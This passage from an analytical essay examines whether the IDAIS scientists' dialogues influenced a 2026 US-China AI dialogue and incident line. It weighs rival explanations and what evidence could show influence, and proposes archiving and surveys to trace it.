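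Several other explanations fit the same dates. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports former officials' view that such talks would help Washington understand China's progress and weaknesses. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that trade negotiators were discussing AI days before the agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, so the AI channel may have grown out of a wider effort.

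Other non-profits could claim some credit too. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials announced plans for the incident line before the two leaders met. All three work for the Institute for Security and Technology, which has its own project on crisis communications. In any case, the idea is too common to trace to one source, because rival governments have had hotlines since the Cold War.

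One phrase in the American text does have a known source. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese government called them an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) traces the American name to President Trump, who had said on social media that he disliked the word "AI".

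### What would count as evidence?

Unusual wording shared by a dialogue's statement and a later agreement would be initial evidence that the dialogue had influence. If "Safety Assurance Framework" appeared in an agreement between the two governments, the Venice statement would be an obvious place to look for its origin. A shared call for "cooperation" or "preparedness" proves very little. An official draft that cited the statement would be stronger evidence, as would an account from a negotiator who had nothing to gain from praising the dialogue.

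The influence of some studies on government decisions can be traced. In 1995 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, found no reason for the United States not to sign a permanent test ban with a standard withdrawal clause. The Arms Control Association says this study had a large effect on President Clinton's decision on the ban. The influence of the Harvard study behind the Nunn–Lugar programme can be traced in a similar way. In both cases, a specific document had a known reader, and a decision followed soon afterwards.

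IDAIS could collect evidence of its meetings' influence without publishing its private discussions. The organisers could ask participants what they think of a few specific proposals before and after each meeting, and keep a dated list of the officials they brief and the drafts they hand over. To show that a meeting mattered, they would need to find an official position that changed after a briefing and check whether the official had already heard the same idea elsewhere.

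Donors could pay for an archive that stays closed for twenty years, with an evaluator whom neither they nor the organisers chose. Some participants might object, particularly those who could get into trouble at home for what they said.
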